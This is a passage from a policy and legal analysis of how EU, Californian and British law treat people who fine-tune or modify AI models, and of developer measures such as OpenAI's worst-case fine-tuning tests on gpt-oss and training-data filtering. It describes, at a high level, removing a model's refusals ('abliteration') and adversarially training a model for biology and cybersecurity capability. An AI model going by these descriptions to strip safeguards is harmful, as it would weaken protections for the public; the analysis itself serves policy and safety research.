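Because the line is a fraction of the original training, it rises with the size of the original model.

| Original model | Original training (FLOP) | One-third line (FLOP) | Rented computing to reach the line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest that normally counts as general-purpose | 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 | $33,000 |
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^23 | $240,000 |
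| 27 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10^24 | 8.1 × 10^23 | $810,000 |
| Model at the American threshold | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | $33 million |

A modifier who spends $100,000 on fine-tuning could become a provider if the original model is the smallest in the table, but not if it is the largest. A modifier of the largest model could use up to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP without becoming a provider, which is more than three times the compute at which the Act presumes that a model trained from scratch has systemic risk.

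The Commission chose a relative threshold to treat people who modify large and small models equally. Fine-tuning on the same data takes ten times as much compute if the model has ten times as many parameters, so a fixed compute threshold would apply to people who modify large models sooner. That is a fair reason to scale the threshold with parameter count, but the threshold also rises with the amount of text used to train the original model. If one 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 3 trillion tokens and another on 15 trillion, training on 2 trillion more would exceed the threshold for the first but not the second.

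Treating modifiers equally also doesn't make the rule proportionate to risk. If the aim is to prevent serious harm, the most capable models deserve the closest attention, yet outsiders are allowed to change those models the most before anyone new becomes responsible. In practice, the original developer's duties partly compensate for this.

The final guidelines also left out a safeguard from the draft, under which someone who modified a model without systemic risk would have become a provider if the original training and the modification together exceeded 10^25 FLOP. If the original training took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the modification adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is enough for a presumption of systemic risk. But the modification is only 31% of the original, so it falls below the one-third threshold. The Commission could still argue that the modification significantly changed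 the systemic risk, since the one-third figure is only an indicator.

As under SB 1047, successive modifiers can together make a large change to a model without any of them reaching the threshold. The guidelines have no rule for adding up modifications by unrelated people.

When someone merges the weights of several models, EU guidance counts the training compute of all of them towards the total for the result. Taken literally, this rule could treat a person who merges two large models in a few minutes as having done an entire training run. The rule applies to the cumulative figure that the Commission uses for models with systemic risk, so it should rarely affect people who merge small models at home.

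### Duties that come with being a provider

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

For a modifier, these duties normally cover only the modification, as set out in Recital 109, part of the Act's explanatory introduction. Someone who fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens would have to document their changes and summarise the new data, but not the 15 trillion tokens used to train the original model. The limit makes sense because modifiers may not know what data the original developer used, and the original developer already has to account for it.

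If the modifier publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence and does not make money from the model, the duties shrink further, to just the copyright policy and the data summary.

These limits do not apply if the original model has systemic risk. A modifier who becomes the provider of such a model takes on all of a frontier developer's duties for the whole model. They must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The Commission argues that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. The published answers leave out this exception and describe the duties as limited to the modification, which could mislead a company that relies only on those answers.

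### Whether the model is on the market

A model that stays on its owner's computer is normally not on the market, so the owner cannot be its provider, however much they train it. However, the Commission treats a model as placed on the market if it is essential to providing a product or service to third parties. A translator who heavily modified a model and used it for clients could therefore count as its provider without uploading it.

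It is unclear when uploading a modified model counts as placing it on the market. The Commission lists a first upload to a public repository as an example, and the uploader, not the hosting website, is the provider. But the Act's definition also requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity", which can include free supply. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product law, suggests that occasional supplies by hobbyists are in principle not commercial. Someone who occasionally uploads a modified model is therefore probably not placing it on the market, while someone with hundreds of releases and paying supporters might be.

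### The exclusion for personal use

The Act's exclusion for personal use covers only the obligations of "deployers who are natural persons" acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act. A deployer is someone who uses an AI system, so the exclusion protects a person who runs a modified model at home but not someone who publishes one, even as a hobby. A hobbyist who publishes has to rely on the one-third rule or on the argument about commercial activity.

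The person in example 1 probably does not have to mark every letter as AI-generated, although a literal reading of the rules could require it. Providers of systems that generate text must make sure that the output carries a machine-readable mark, and a person can become the provider of an AI *system* (a model together with the software that makes it usable) by putting it into service for their own use. But a provider has to put the system into service "under its own name or trademark", which hardly describes someone running a program on their own laptop.

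### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

The AI Act also has a rule about "substantial modification", which is easy to confuse with the one-third rule. Article 25 concerns high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, and not general-purpose models. Someone else becomes the provider of a high-risk system if they:

- put their own name on it
- substantially modify it, and it remains high-risk
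- change the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in the first safety assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the rules or changes its purpose. The amount of computing used does not matter. Someone who sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants for a local business could become the provider of a high-risk system without changing any of the model's weights. The duties of a high-risk provider are far heavier than the duty to provide a data summary.

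The original provider then stops being responsible for that particular system, but must help the new provider. Under the amended Act, this help includes sharing technical documentation and known weaknesses, and giving access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly ruling out high-risk uses of its system.

A vague description can also make a system high-risk. In draft guidelines from May 2026, the Commission proposed that a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider presents it as broadly useful and does not exclude them (Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*). A person who publishes a general assistant would be wise to add a sentence ruling out uses such as hiring. The think tank CERRE notes in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that the purpose and risk of general-purpose and agentic systems can be especially hard to determine.

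### Changes in 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU regulation that amends the Act, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and education, now come under those rules in December 2027, and AI safety components in products follow in August 2028. The regulation did not change the definition of a general-purpose model or the 10^25 presumption, or write the one-third rule into law.

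The guidelines do not appear to have changed either. In May 2026, the European Commission's website still offered the version of July 18, 2025. Mondaq dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to July 18, 2026, but the year is probably an error, since the day and month match the 2025 version.

An amendment to the Act, important for some private modifiers, bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. Providers had until December 2, 2026 to comply. The ban applies if the system's purpose is to make such material, or if such material is a foreseeable result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. It has no compute threshold, and the Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not apply to it. But the ban on use covers only deployers, which excludes people acting privately, so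 punishing private users is mostly a matter for national criminal law.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For an individual with little or no turnover, the maximum is €15 million, although a fine near that would clearly be disproportionate for a hobbyist. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

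The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to know how strictly it will apply the one-third indicator. It can use the powers only against providers, which excludes almost everyone who fine-tunes a model at home.

### Where the five examples fall

None of the five modifiers comes close to using a third of the compute that trained the original model. Even with the smallest model that normally counts as general-purpose, the agent in example 5 would need about 23,000 nights, or 63 years, to reach that threshold.

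| Example | Provider of a new general-purpose model? | Other parts of the AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Model trained on letters, kept at home | No | Personal use, so no duties as a deployer |
| 2. Safeguards removed, kept at home | No | The same as example 1 |
| 3. Safeguards removed, published | No under the indicator; arguable if the original has systemic risk | None specific to missing safeguards |
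| 4. Image generator, published | No | Possibly marking of output; the ban on sexual images if it is made for them or lacks precautions |
| 5. Agent that retrains a small model | No | Personal use, unless it does high-risk work |

Example 3 is the most doubtful. Abliteration uses almost no training compute, so it clearly does not meet the indicator. But if the original model has systemic risk, removing its safeguards could cause a "significant change" in that risk, which is the written test. To rely on this argument, the Commission would have to set aside its own indicator and show that the upload was a commercial activity. The argument does not apply to most models small enough to run at home, because they do not have systemic risk and abliteration adds little to their abilities.

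The marking duty and the ban in example 4 apply to systems, but an adapter does nothing until someone loads it into a program with the original model. A modifier who uploads only the adapter could therefore argue that whoever runs that program is the provider of the system. The argument is much weaker for someone who offers the generator through a website.

### Judging a model by its behaviour

The Commission based the one-third line on an "expectation" that that much training would change a model significantly, and the guidelines cite no experiment in support. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) explored the alternative of measuring the change itself in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service.

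Their preferred method gives each model a score in each of four broad areas of ability and adds up the differences:

distance = |change in ability 1| + |change in ability 2| + |change in ability 3| + |change in ability 4|

Suppose the original scores 3, 4, 2 and 5, and the modified copy scores 3, 5, 2 and 3. The distance is 0 + 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. If this exceeds a limit the authorities have chosen, the copy counts as a new model. As long as each ability moves in the same direction, the distances from successive changes add up. An authority could therefore compare the last model in a chain with the first to measure the combined effect of many small modifications, which the one-third rule misses.

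The other method compares how two models answer the same multiple-choice questions. For each question, the tester calculates how likely the models are to pick the same option. The average is then corrected for the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With an observed agreement of 0.8 and a chance agreement of 0.5, the similarity is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. A value of 1 means the models always make the same choice with complete confidence, and 0 means they are no more alike than unrelated models. This method is better at detecting narrow changes, but the result depends heavily on which questions are used.

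Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the ability scores because breadth defines a general-purpose model. The scores make sense for deciding whether a model is new, but less sense for deciding whether it is dangerous. Fine-tuning a model to be much better at one hazardous task might barely change its four broad scores, and abliterating it might not change them at all. The researchers acknowledge that a model's tendencies, and so its risk, can change while its abilities stay the same, but they leave measuring tendencies to future work. A behavioural test for private modifications would also need to measure refusals, which takes fairly little work.

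Testing every modified model still takes more work than estimating compute, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also considered shortcuts, including the cost of the change, its compute, the amount and variety of data, and the number of weights it altered. They concluded that linking any of these to changed behaviour requires experiments. For example, adapters can achieve a change with less compute than full fine-tuning, and removing an ability is much easier than adding one. They propose applying one common method at a time to several models, at different strengths, and setting a limit only if the shortcut predicts the change in behaviour well. If they are right, a single fraction for every kind of modification is unlikely to work well.

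Even good experiments would not determine the limit, and Pacchiardi and colleagues deliberately left the numbers to policymakers. Their method also excludes changes to prompts and to the software around a model, because these do not alter the model itself. It would therefore miss many of the gains in ability that a private user can get without training.

Legal scholars have instead proposed that the original developer and the modifier jointly test the original and modified models. A new database would record general-purpose models and their modifications. Small companies would have simpler paperwork but would remain liable for harm. The scholars also want the AI Act to match the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, so that anyone who becomes the provider of a new model also becomes its manufacturer and can be held liable for its defects.

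Matching the two laws would make responsibility easier to trace, but the choice of threshold would matter more. If the one-third line decided who counts as a manufacturer, almost no modifier would qualify, not even a company that sold a badly modified model. More of these companies would be liable under a test based on the effects of the change. Many hobbyists would be unaffected, because the revised directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026.

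## Rules with no exemption for small modifiers

The American and European thresholds leave out nearly every private modifier. In 2026, California and Britain each passed a law that applies to modifications of any size. California's law requires anyone who offers the public an AI system that makes images, video or audio to put hidden labels on them. Britain's law bans AI models made or adapted to produce images of child sexual abuse, including copies that never leave their owner's computer.

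### Who California's law covers

The California AI Transparency Act took effect on August 2, 2026. At first it applied only to providers whose generative AI systems had more than a million monthly visitors or users, which in practice meant large companies. Senate Bill 1000, which Governor Newsom signed on September 30, removed that threshold. The bill took effect the same day, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026).

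Under the enacted text on CalMatters (2026), a "covered provider" is now a person who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. The person does not have to live in California, earn money from the system or have any users. The definition includes systems that generate text, but the duties apply only to images, video and audio, as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* points out, so someone who publishes a text-only model has nothing to label.

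Systems designed mainly as assistive technology for people with disabilities are exempt until 2029. Someone who fine-tunes a voice model to preserve the voices of people losing their speech could qualify, but falsely claiming the exemption carries a penalty of $50,000 per violation.

A California Assembly committee analysis of the June draft listed the removal of the threshold among "various minor adjustments" to the Act. The change was minor for companies the Act already covered, but it may have given hobbyists who publish image generators their first AI-specific duties under American law.

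### The hidden label and the tool for reading it

The Act calls the label a "latent disclosure", meaning data that software can read but a viewer does not normally see. The label must record the provider, the system and its version, the date and time, whether the system created or altered the content, and a unique identifier. The file can contain this information or link to a permanent web page that does. The label must also work with widely recognised industry standards and be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Small edits, such as cropping a photo or changing its brightness, do not require a label.

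Providers must also offer a free tool for reading the labels. Anyone should be able to upload a file, or paste a link to one, and find out whether the provider's system made or altered it. The tool must work from inside other software and may not reveal personal information without consent.

Few individuals could build and maintain such a tool, so SB 1000 lets a provider direct people to someone else's. That tool must comply with the Act, be able to read the provider's labels, and be easy to find through the user interface of the provider's system. If a suitable tool exists, a hobbyist may only need to add a link to it.

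### Whether a hobbyist's image model counts

Before SB 1000 became law, some open-source developers warned that it would apply personally to anyone who published a fine-tuned image generator. The enacted text mostly supports their warning.

The definition does not limit "person" to businesses. Weights that anyone in California can download are publicly accessible in the ordinary sense, and under the Act's separate definition of a hosting platform, offering weights for download is a way of making a system available. A modifier who uploads a complete fine-tuned model has also produced something, even if most of the model's abilities come from the original developer.

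The argument is weaker for adapters, the usual form for a modified image generator. As under the EU's rules, someone who uploads an adapter can argue that it is not a system until it is combined with the original model. Someone who merged the same adapter into the original and uploaded the complete weights could not make that claim, although both uploads lead to identical pictures.

A modifier could also claim to be only a licensee of the original developer, because the Act has separate rules for licensees who modify a provider's system. But a person can be both a licensee and a provider, and the Act assumes that licensees have obligations of their own. The person in example 4 is therefore probably covered if they publish complete weights, but possibly not if they publish an adapter. The amended law is two months old, so courts have had little chance to settle this.

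### What is "technically feasible"

The labelling duty applies only "to the extent it is technically feasible". Someone who runs a small image-generation website can comply easily, because the site's software can label each file before the visitor receives it. Compliance is harder for someone who publishes weights, because other people make the images on their own computers, with software that the modifier does not control. The weights determine what is in an image, but a separate program normally adds the label.

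Developers can build a mark into a model's weights. In 2023, Pierre Fernandez and colleagues trained an image generator to put the same invisible pattern into every picture, a method they called Stable Signature. A fixed pattern can identify the model that made a picture but not the time it was made. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further to weaken the pattern, so a modifier who publishes weights can't promise that the label will be hard to remove.

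The feasibility condition could therefore cancel the labelling duty for published weights, or it could require modifiers to do what they can, such as supplying a program that labels pictures by default, even if users can switch it off. The second reading better fits the words "to the extent", which suggest that a provider who cannot comply fully should still comply in part.

The duty to offer a verification tool has no feasibility condition, so on paper a modifier who cannot label anything must still give the public a way to check for labels. Using a third party's tool is also awkward, because a file of weights has no user interface in which to put a link. The obvious workaround is to put the link on the download page, though the Act does not mention this option.

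### Penalties that do not shrink with the provider

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day a provider remains in violation counts separately. A hobbyist who left an unlabelled generator online for 30 days could owe $150,000. After 200 days the total would be $1 million, the maximum for one violation by a large developer under SB 53. Only the Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can sue for the penalty, and a provider who loses also pays the plaintiff's legal costs.

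The Act sets the penalty at $5,000 rather than "up to" that amount, so judges have little room to reduce it for an individual except under constitutional limits on excessive fines. City attorneys are unlikely to spend months pursuing a hobbyist with a few dozen downloads, but only their discretion protects that hobbyist. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) warned that widening the definition of a provider could bring more court cases, at an unknown cost to the state.

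### Sites that host weights

An earlier amendment, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), prohibits platforms that host generative AI systems from knowingly making available a system that does not place the Act's disclosures. The prohibition starts on January 1, 2027, according to Plural Policy's (2025) summary. The definition of a hosting platform has no minimum size, so it covers a small project's download page as well as Hugging Face and GitHub.

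SB 1000 kept this duty but removed the million-user threshold, so a hosting site has to consider systems from every provider, where it would otherwise have had to consider only those from a few large ones. Another 2026 law, AB 2713, also expands the Act, according to Mondaq.

Taken literally, the hosting rule would forbid sites to offer language models, because text-only systems place no disclosures. A court would more likely read it as covering only systems that lack a disclosure the Act requires. The obligations of both hosts and modifiers would then depend on the feasibility condition. If labelling is not feasible for published weights, sites can keep hosting unlabelled image models, but if it is, many of the image adapters now online may have to change or become unavailable in California.

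The word "knowingly" protects a site that has not examined its three million models. If the site runs automatic checks on uploads, it learns which models break the rule and has to act on the results, so the rule discourages checking by making it riskier. This is unhelpful because cheap automatic checks were among the more promising forms of light oversight discussed earlier.

Sites could instead ask uploaders to declare that their models comply, or block visitors from California. The rule that counts each day separately does not list hosting platforms, so they may face smaller penalties than providers. But if each unlabelled model were one violation, penalties for the 37,779 adapters for Black Forest Labs' image generators on Hugging Face alone would total $189 million. A cautious legal department might therefore remove doubtful models without reviewing each one.

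### The legislature's reasons and the open-source objections

The legislature found that letting people verify where content came from is "paramount to combating misinformation and disinformation", and cited elections, public health and fraud. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) starts from the idea that photographs and recordings can be powerful evidence of the truth. The Senate passed an earlier version of the bill 33 to 1 in May, according to FastDemocracy's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026).

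These reasons explain why labels are useful, but the findings contain no specific reason for including small providers. The most likely reason is that a convincing fake does the same damage whether it comes from a popular service or a hobbyist's model. Under the old threshold, someone who wanted unlabelled pictures could use a smaller system.

Someone who wants unlabeled pictures can still get them by stripping the label or running an older model. Labels will mainly help when strangers later share honestly made pictures without context. The benefit from any one small model is modest, so the case for including hobbyists depends on keeping their costs very low.

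Open-source groups, including a coalition that GitHub joined, focused on the rules for licensees. The August draft would have required providers to reserve the right to revoke licences, and to end the licence of anyone they knew had modified a system so that it no longer complied. Common open-source licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 do not let a developer withdraw permission for that reason. The free-software advocate Bradley Kuhn replied that GitHub had misunderstood how such licences work, and that the AI systems were not truly free software.

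The final law partly addresses the objection. A provider who knows that an identifiable licensee has broken the rules can now send a notice within 72 hours instead of ending the licence. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using and sharing it, and to report back. If the licensee does neither, the provider must tell the Attorney General. Providers do not have to monitor anyone, so a developer whose users download the model anonymously will rarely have to act. But the rule still relies on a developer's notice to stop someone from using a copy, and by then other people may have copied the modified model many times.

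### Britain's offence

AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were already illegal in Britain. Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains that Parliament extended the law in 1994 to cover images that merely look like photographs. But a model fine-tuned to produce such images was not itself illegal.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* closes that gap by making it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images or facilitating their creation. A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, which is broad enough to cover a complete set of model weights or an adapter. The Act sets no threshold for computing, cost or number of users, and it applies even if the model is never published or used.

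The maximum sentence is five years in prison. In England and Wales, anyone sentenced to at least a year also falls under the rules for registered sex offenders. If a company commits the offence, directors who agreed to it or deliberately ignored it are guilty too.

Defendants have several defences, but have to prove them:

- Someone who possessed or supplied the model did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect.
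- Someone received it without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time.
- The person was preventing or investigating crime, or was working for the intelligence services or the communications regulator, Ofcom.

Websites are not liable for a user's upload if they did not know what it was and remove it promptly once they find out. Similarly, a site that finds a prohibited model has to act, but finding it does not make the site liable for hosting it before then.

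The Act contains no general defence for research. According to the official announcement *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source as reports*, the ban on creating child abuse images had prevented developers from testing whether their safeguards worked. The government can separately authorise organisations to test models, but a private researcher without authorisation would take a serious legal risk.

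The Act became law on April 29, 2026, but this offence did not start then. Under the Act, ministers in London choose the start date for England and Wales, while the authorities in Scotland and Northern Ireland choose their own. In late August the official text still marked all three versions as not in force. In its guide for police, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the law firm DWF describes a first batch of provisions that started on June 29 and expects others in stages. Some new pornography offences followed on November 6, according to The Indian Express' *UK to ban porn depicting strangulation, incest from November 6* (2026).

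### The evidence behind it

The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* relies mainly on the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse images online and gets them removed. The IWF assessed more than 15,000 AI-generated images and videos in 2024 and 2025. It identified 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385%, which implies 13 in 2024. Better detection could explain part of the increase, but the increase is far too large for that to be the only cause, and video generators improved greatly in the same period.

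These figures count images and videos, not altered models. The most direct evidence about models is a web page the IWF found with links to models fine-tuned on the likenesses of 128 named abuse victims. The factsheet also reports that offenders sell such models at a considerable profit. The police assessments it cites mostly concern the forums where offenders meet and share images, so they support other parts of the Act more than this one.

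Nobody has published a reliable count of these models. This gap matters less than it would for a rule that burdened many innocent people, because the offence covers only models made or adapted for a purpose that is never legitimate for private users. Even if there were only a few hundred such models, most people who modify image generators would lose nothing from the ban.

### Mixed purposes and fake intimate images

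The government says that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and targets people who optimise models specifically for abuse images. The wording fits that aim, since a general image generator that someone later misuses was not "made or adapted for" that use. The offence is harder to apply if a hobbyist fine-tunes a model to make pornography of adults and it also readily produces illegal images of children. If the hobbyist never intended or advertised this, prosecutors would struggle to show that the model was made or adapted for it. But an advertisement, or the choice of training material, could be strong evidence that it was.

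The Act treats tools for making fake intimate images of adults more leniently. Making, adapting or supplying such a tool has been an offence since June 29, 2026, with a maximum sentence of three years, but the offence does not cover possession. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on it. The offence applies if a reasonable person would consider that the defendant made or supplied the tool for that use. Defendants have a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to stop people from making images without consent. The offence about child abuse images has no such defence, because no precaution could make the tool's purpose acceptable.

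Photorealism also matters in Scotland, where the offence covers only photographs and images that look like them. The version for England and Wales covers both realistic images and certain drawings or cartoons. The criminal lawyer Daniel Jackson told GLI News, in an article carried by Mondaq, that AI images increasingly fall between the clearly artificial and the photorealistic. Whether an image is photorealistic could decide a Scottish case on this offence, but it would rarely decide an English one.

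### Comparable rules in the EU and the United States

The EU's closest counterpart, the 2026 amendment to the AI Act described in the previous section, also has no size threshold but leaves the regulation of private users to national criminal law.

American law makes it harder to punish what people keep at home. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects the private possession of obscene material, though it later allowed states to ban possession of sexual images of real children. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on *Stanley* to dismiss a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images of children, but let charges of producing and distributing them proceed. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) examines how American and British law differ on this point. An American ban on merely possessing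 a generator of such images would probably face a similar challenge, at least if nobody had trained it on images of real children.

### Where the five examples fall

| Example | California's AI Transparency Act | Britain's offence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Model trained on letters, kept at home | No duties | Not covered |
| 2. Safeguards removed, kept at home | No duties | Not covered |
| 3. Safeguards removed, published | Probably a covered provider, but with no text to label | Not covered |
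| 4. Image generator, published | Probably covered if the upload is a complete model; doubtful for an adapter | Covered only if made or adapted for abuse images |
| 5. Agent that retrains a small model | No duties while the system is private | Not covered |

Of the laws considered so far, California's is the first that probably imposes a continuing duty, backed by heavy fines, on one of the five modifiers. The duty would fall on the person who published an image generator, which may be harmless, while the person who published a strong language model without safeguards has no duties under the law. Removing a size threshold therefore does not make a rule proportionate to risk in general, since this one covers only the risk of deception with realistic media.

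### Two different reasons for ignoring size

Applying SB 1000 to everyone is justified only if compliance takes little time and money. If adding a label takes an hour and prevents a little confusion, there is little reason to exempt anyone, and policing an exemption would take work. The link to a third party's tool and the absence of a monitoring duty keep the burden low, but the daily penalties and the uncertainty about published weights add to it. A hobbyist who needs a lawyer to find out what "technically feasible" means will spend far more on legal advice than on the label. California could fix much of this by listing a few simple steps that count as compliance for people who publish weights, and by giving individuals time to correct a mistake before any penalty begins.

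Parliament decided that nobody should adapt a model for this purpose, so the British offence burdens no legitimate activity and need not be easy to comply with. Once the offence is in force, police will be able to enforce it inside the home with warrants, as they already do for the images themselves, and to act when they find a model but no images.

A rule based on purpose can also distinguish cases that a compute threshold would treat identically. If two people each fine-tune the same image generator for two hours, one on watercolours and the other to make abuse images, the British offence covers only the second.

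This approach works best when a purpose is both narrow and indefensible. A model adapted to help design biological weapons might qualify, although governments and authorised laboratories would need exceptions for defensive work. Removing a language model's safeguards has a much less specific purpose, because the same altered copy can serve a scammer, a security researcher or someone who dislikes refusals. Three-quarters of the software projects that 10a Labs found built on such models could be used for good or bad ends. Banning example 3 by its purpose would require a court to decide what the publisher wanted strangers to do with a general-purpose model, when often the publisher would have had no particular use in mind.

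## Duties placed on the original developer

An authority that cannot inspect hundreds of thousands of modified models could still supervise the 20 developers whose models people modify most. Before release, a developer can test how dangerous its model becomes when others modify it, or train it so that some modifications have little effect. The developer can also keep the weights private and let customers fine-tune the model only on its own servers.

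### OpenAI's worst-case test

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Until then, developers of open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which reveals little about a copy whose refusals someone has removed. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach, in which OpenAI's researchers made dangerous versions of the larger model themselves, measured what those versions could do, and kept them private.

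The study covered biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety policy also tracks AI self-improvement, but the researchers left it out because they judged the model far from dangerous in that area. They removed the model's refusals and then trained it to perform as well as possible in each domain. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least $1 million who could not build a comparable model from scratch. At the prices used earlier, $1 million buys about two million times as much computing as the home fine-tuning job of two hours and forty minutes. The study therefore aimed to estimate an upper limit well above what a private user could reach with the methods of the time.

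OpenAI calls a model's capability "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below that level, and with three Chinese open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The comparison with o3 helps show how dangerous gpt-oss could become in absolute terms, and the other comparisons help show how much risk it adds beyond that of open models already available.

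| gpt-oss after the added training, compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same model before it | Much better on many tests, partly because it no longer refused | Slightly better at most, within the margin of error |
| o3 | One point better on one internal test, worse on the other three | No better on any test |
| Open models | Generally the most capable, often by a small margin | Not compared |
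| Human experts | Better on some written questions, worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures | Not compared |

In separate biology tests with the non-profit SecureBio, the altered model did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web access. In the hardest cybersecurity tests, which simulate breaking into a network step by step, every model scored 0% unless given hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management, which specialised training did little to fix.

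OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability in either domain, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues write that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already public, and that their findings contributed to the decision to release.

The comparison with other open models is flawed because the researchers did not give those models the same added training. This makes gpt-oss look riskier by comparison than it was, so the flaw does not undermine the decision. OpenAI's limited training data and basic agent software are a more serious concern, because a skilled attacker might have got more out of the model than OpenAI did.

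### What outsiders could check

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR (2025) judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six most urgent ones. The sixth was to publish clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology but did not disclose them. Outsiders can therefore see the scores but don't know which ones would have stopped the release.

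METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. It could recommend only what OpenAI could do within 14 business days, and it did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

The review also left out cases where private users modify a model that someone else has already retrained. For example, a biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss heavily for legitimate research and publish the result. Hobbyists who altered that version would be starting from a more capable model than the one OpenAI tested. The original developer can therefore test its own model thoroughly and still miss the effects of later modifications.

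### How long the result holds

According to Casper and colleagues, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month. OpenAI cannot withdraw those copies, so its conclusion has to hold for as long as people use them.

The finding about marginal risk has become more reassuring with time, because newer open models have overtaken gpt-oss and few attackers would now choose it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, was only a few months behind leading closed models on cybersecurity and biology tasks and refused none of the risky ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a report in which GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the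 updates.

The finding about absolute capability, by contrast, may become less reassuring over time. OpenAI measured what its own methods could get out of the weights in 2025, but better training methods or agent software could later get more out of the same weights. Modifiers can also fine-tune gpt-oss on explanations written by newer models, a method that Davidson and colleagues estimated to bring large gains on some tasks. A developer could repeat the test every year and publish the result. It would be too late to recall the model, but hosting websites and public health agencies would have a warning.

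Wallace and colleagues themselves advise weighing absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because the small steps between releases can add up.

Developers of open models get some warning from closed ones. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Private users are further behind, as Mozilla's best open model for a single graphics processor scored 40 on a general index of ability, 23 points below the top score.

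### Keeping knowledge out of the weights

Training a model to refuse leaves dangerous knowledge in its weights, where anyone who removes the refusals can use it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep that knowledge out from the start. They filtered out text on "dual-use" biology, which is useful for both medicine and weapons, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each.

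A first filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of specialised vocabulary. In the strictest version, the team discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In a less strict version, a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents from the final stage and restored the harmless ones, so that stage lost only about 5%. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

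The resulting models did no better than chance on one type of question about the filtered subjects, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The team then tried to teach them the missing knowledge, using up to 10,000 training steps (adjustments of the weights) on 305 million tokens of biology text. The filtered models largely resisted this, whereas earlier defences, which suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, had failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

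The standard formula puts those 10,000 steps in perspective:

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3.05 × 10^8) ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP

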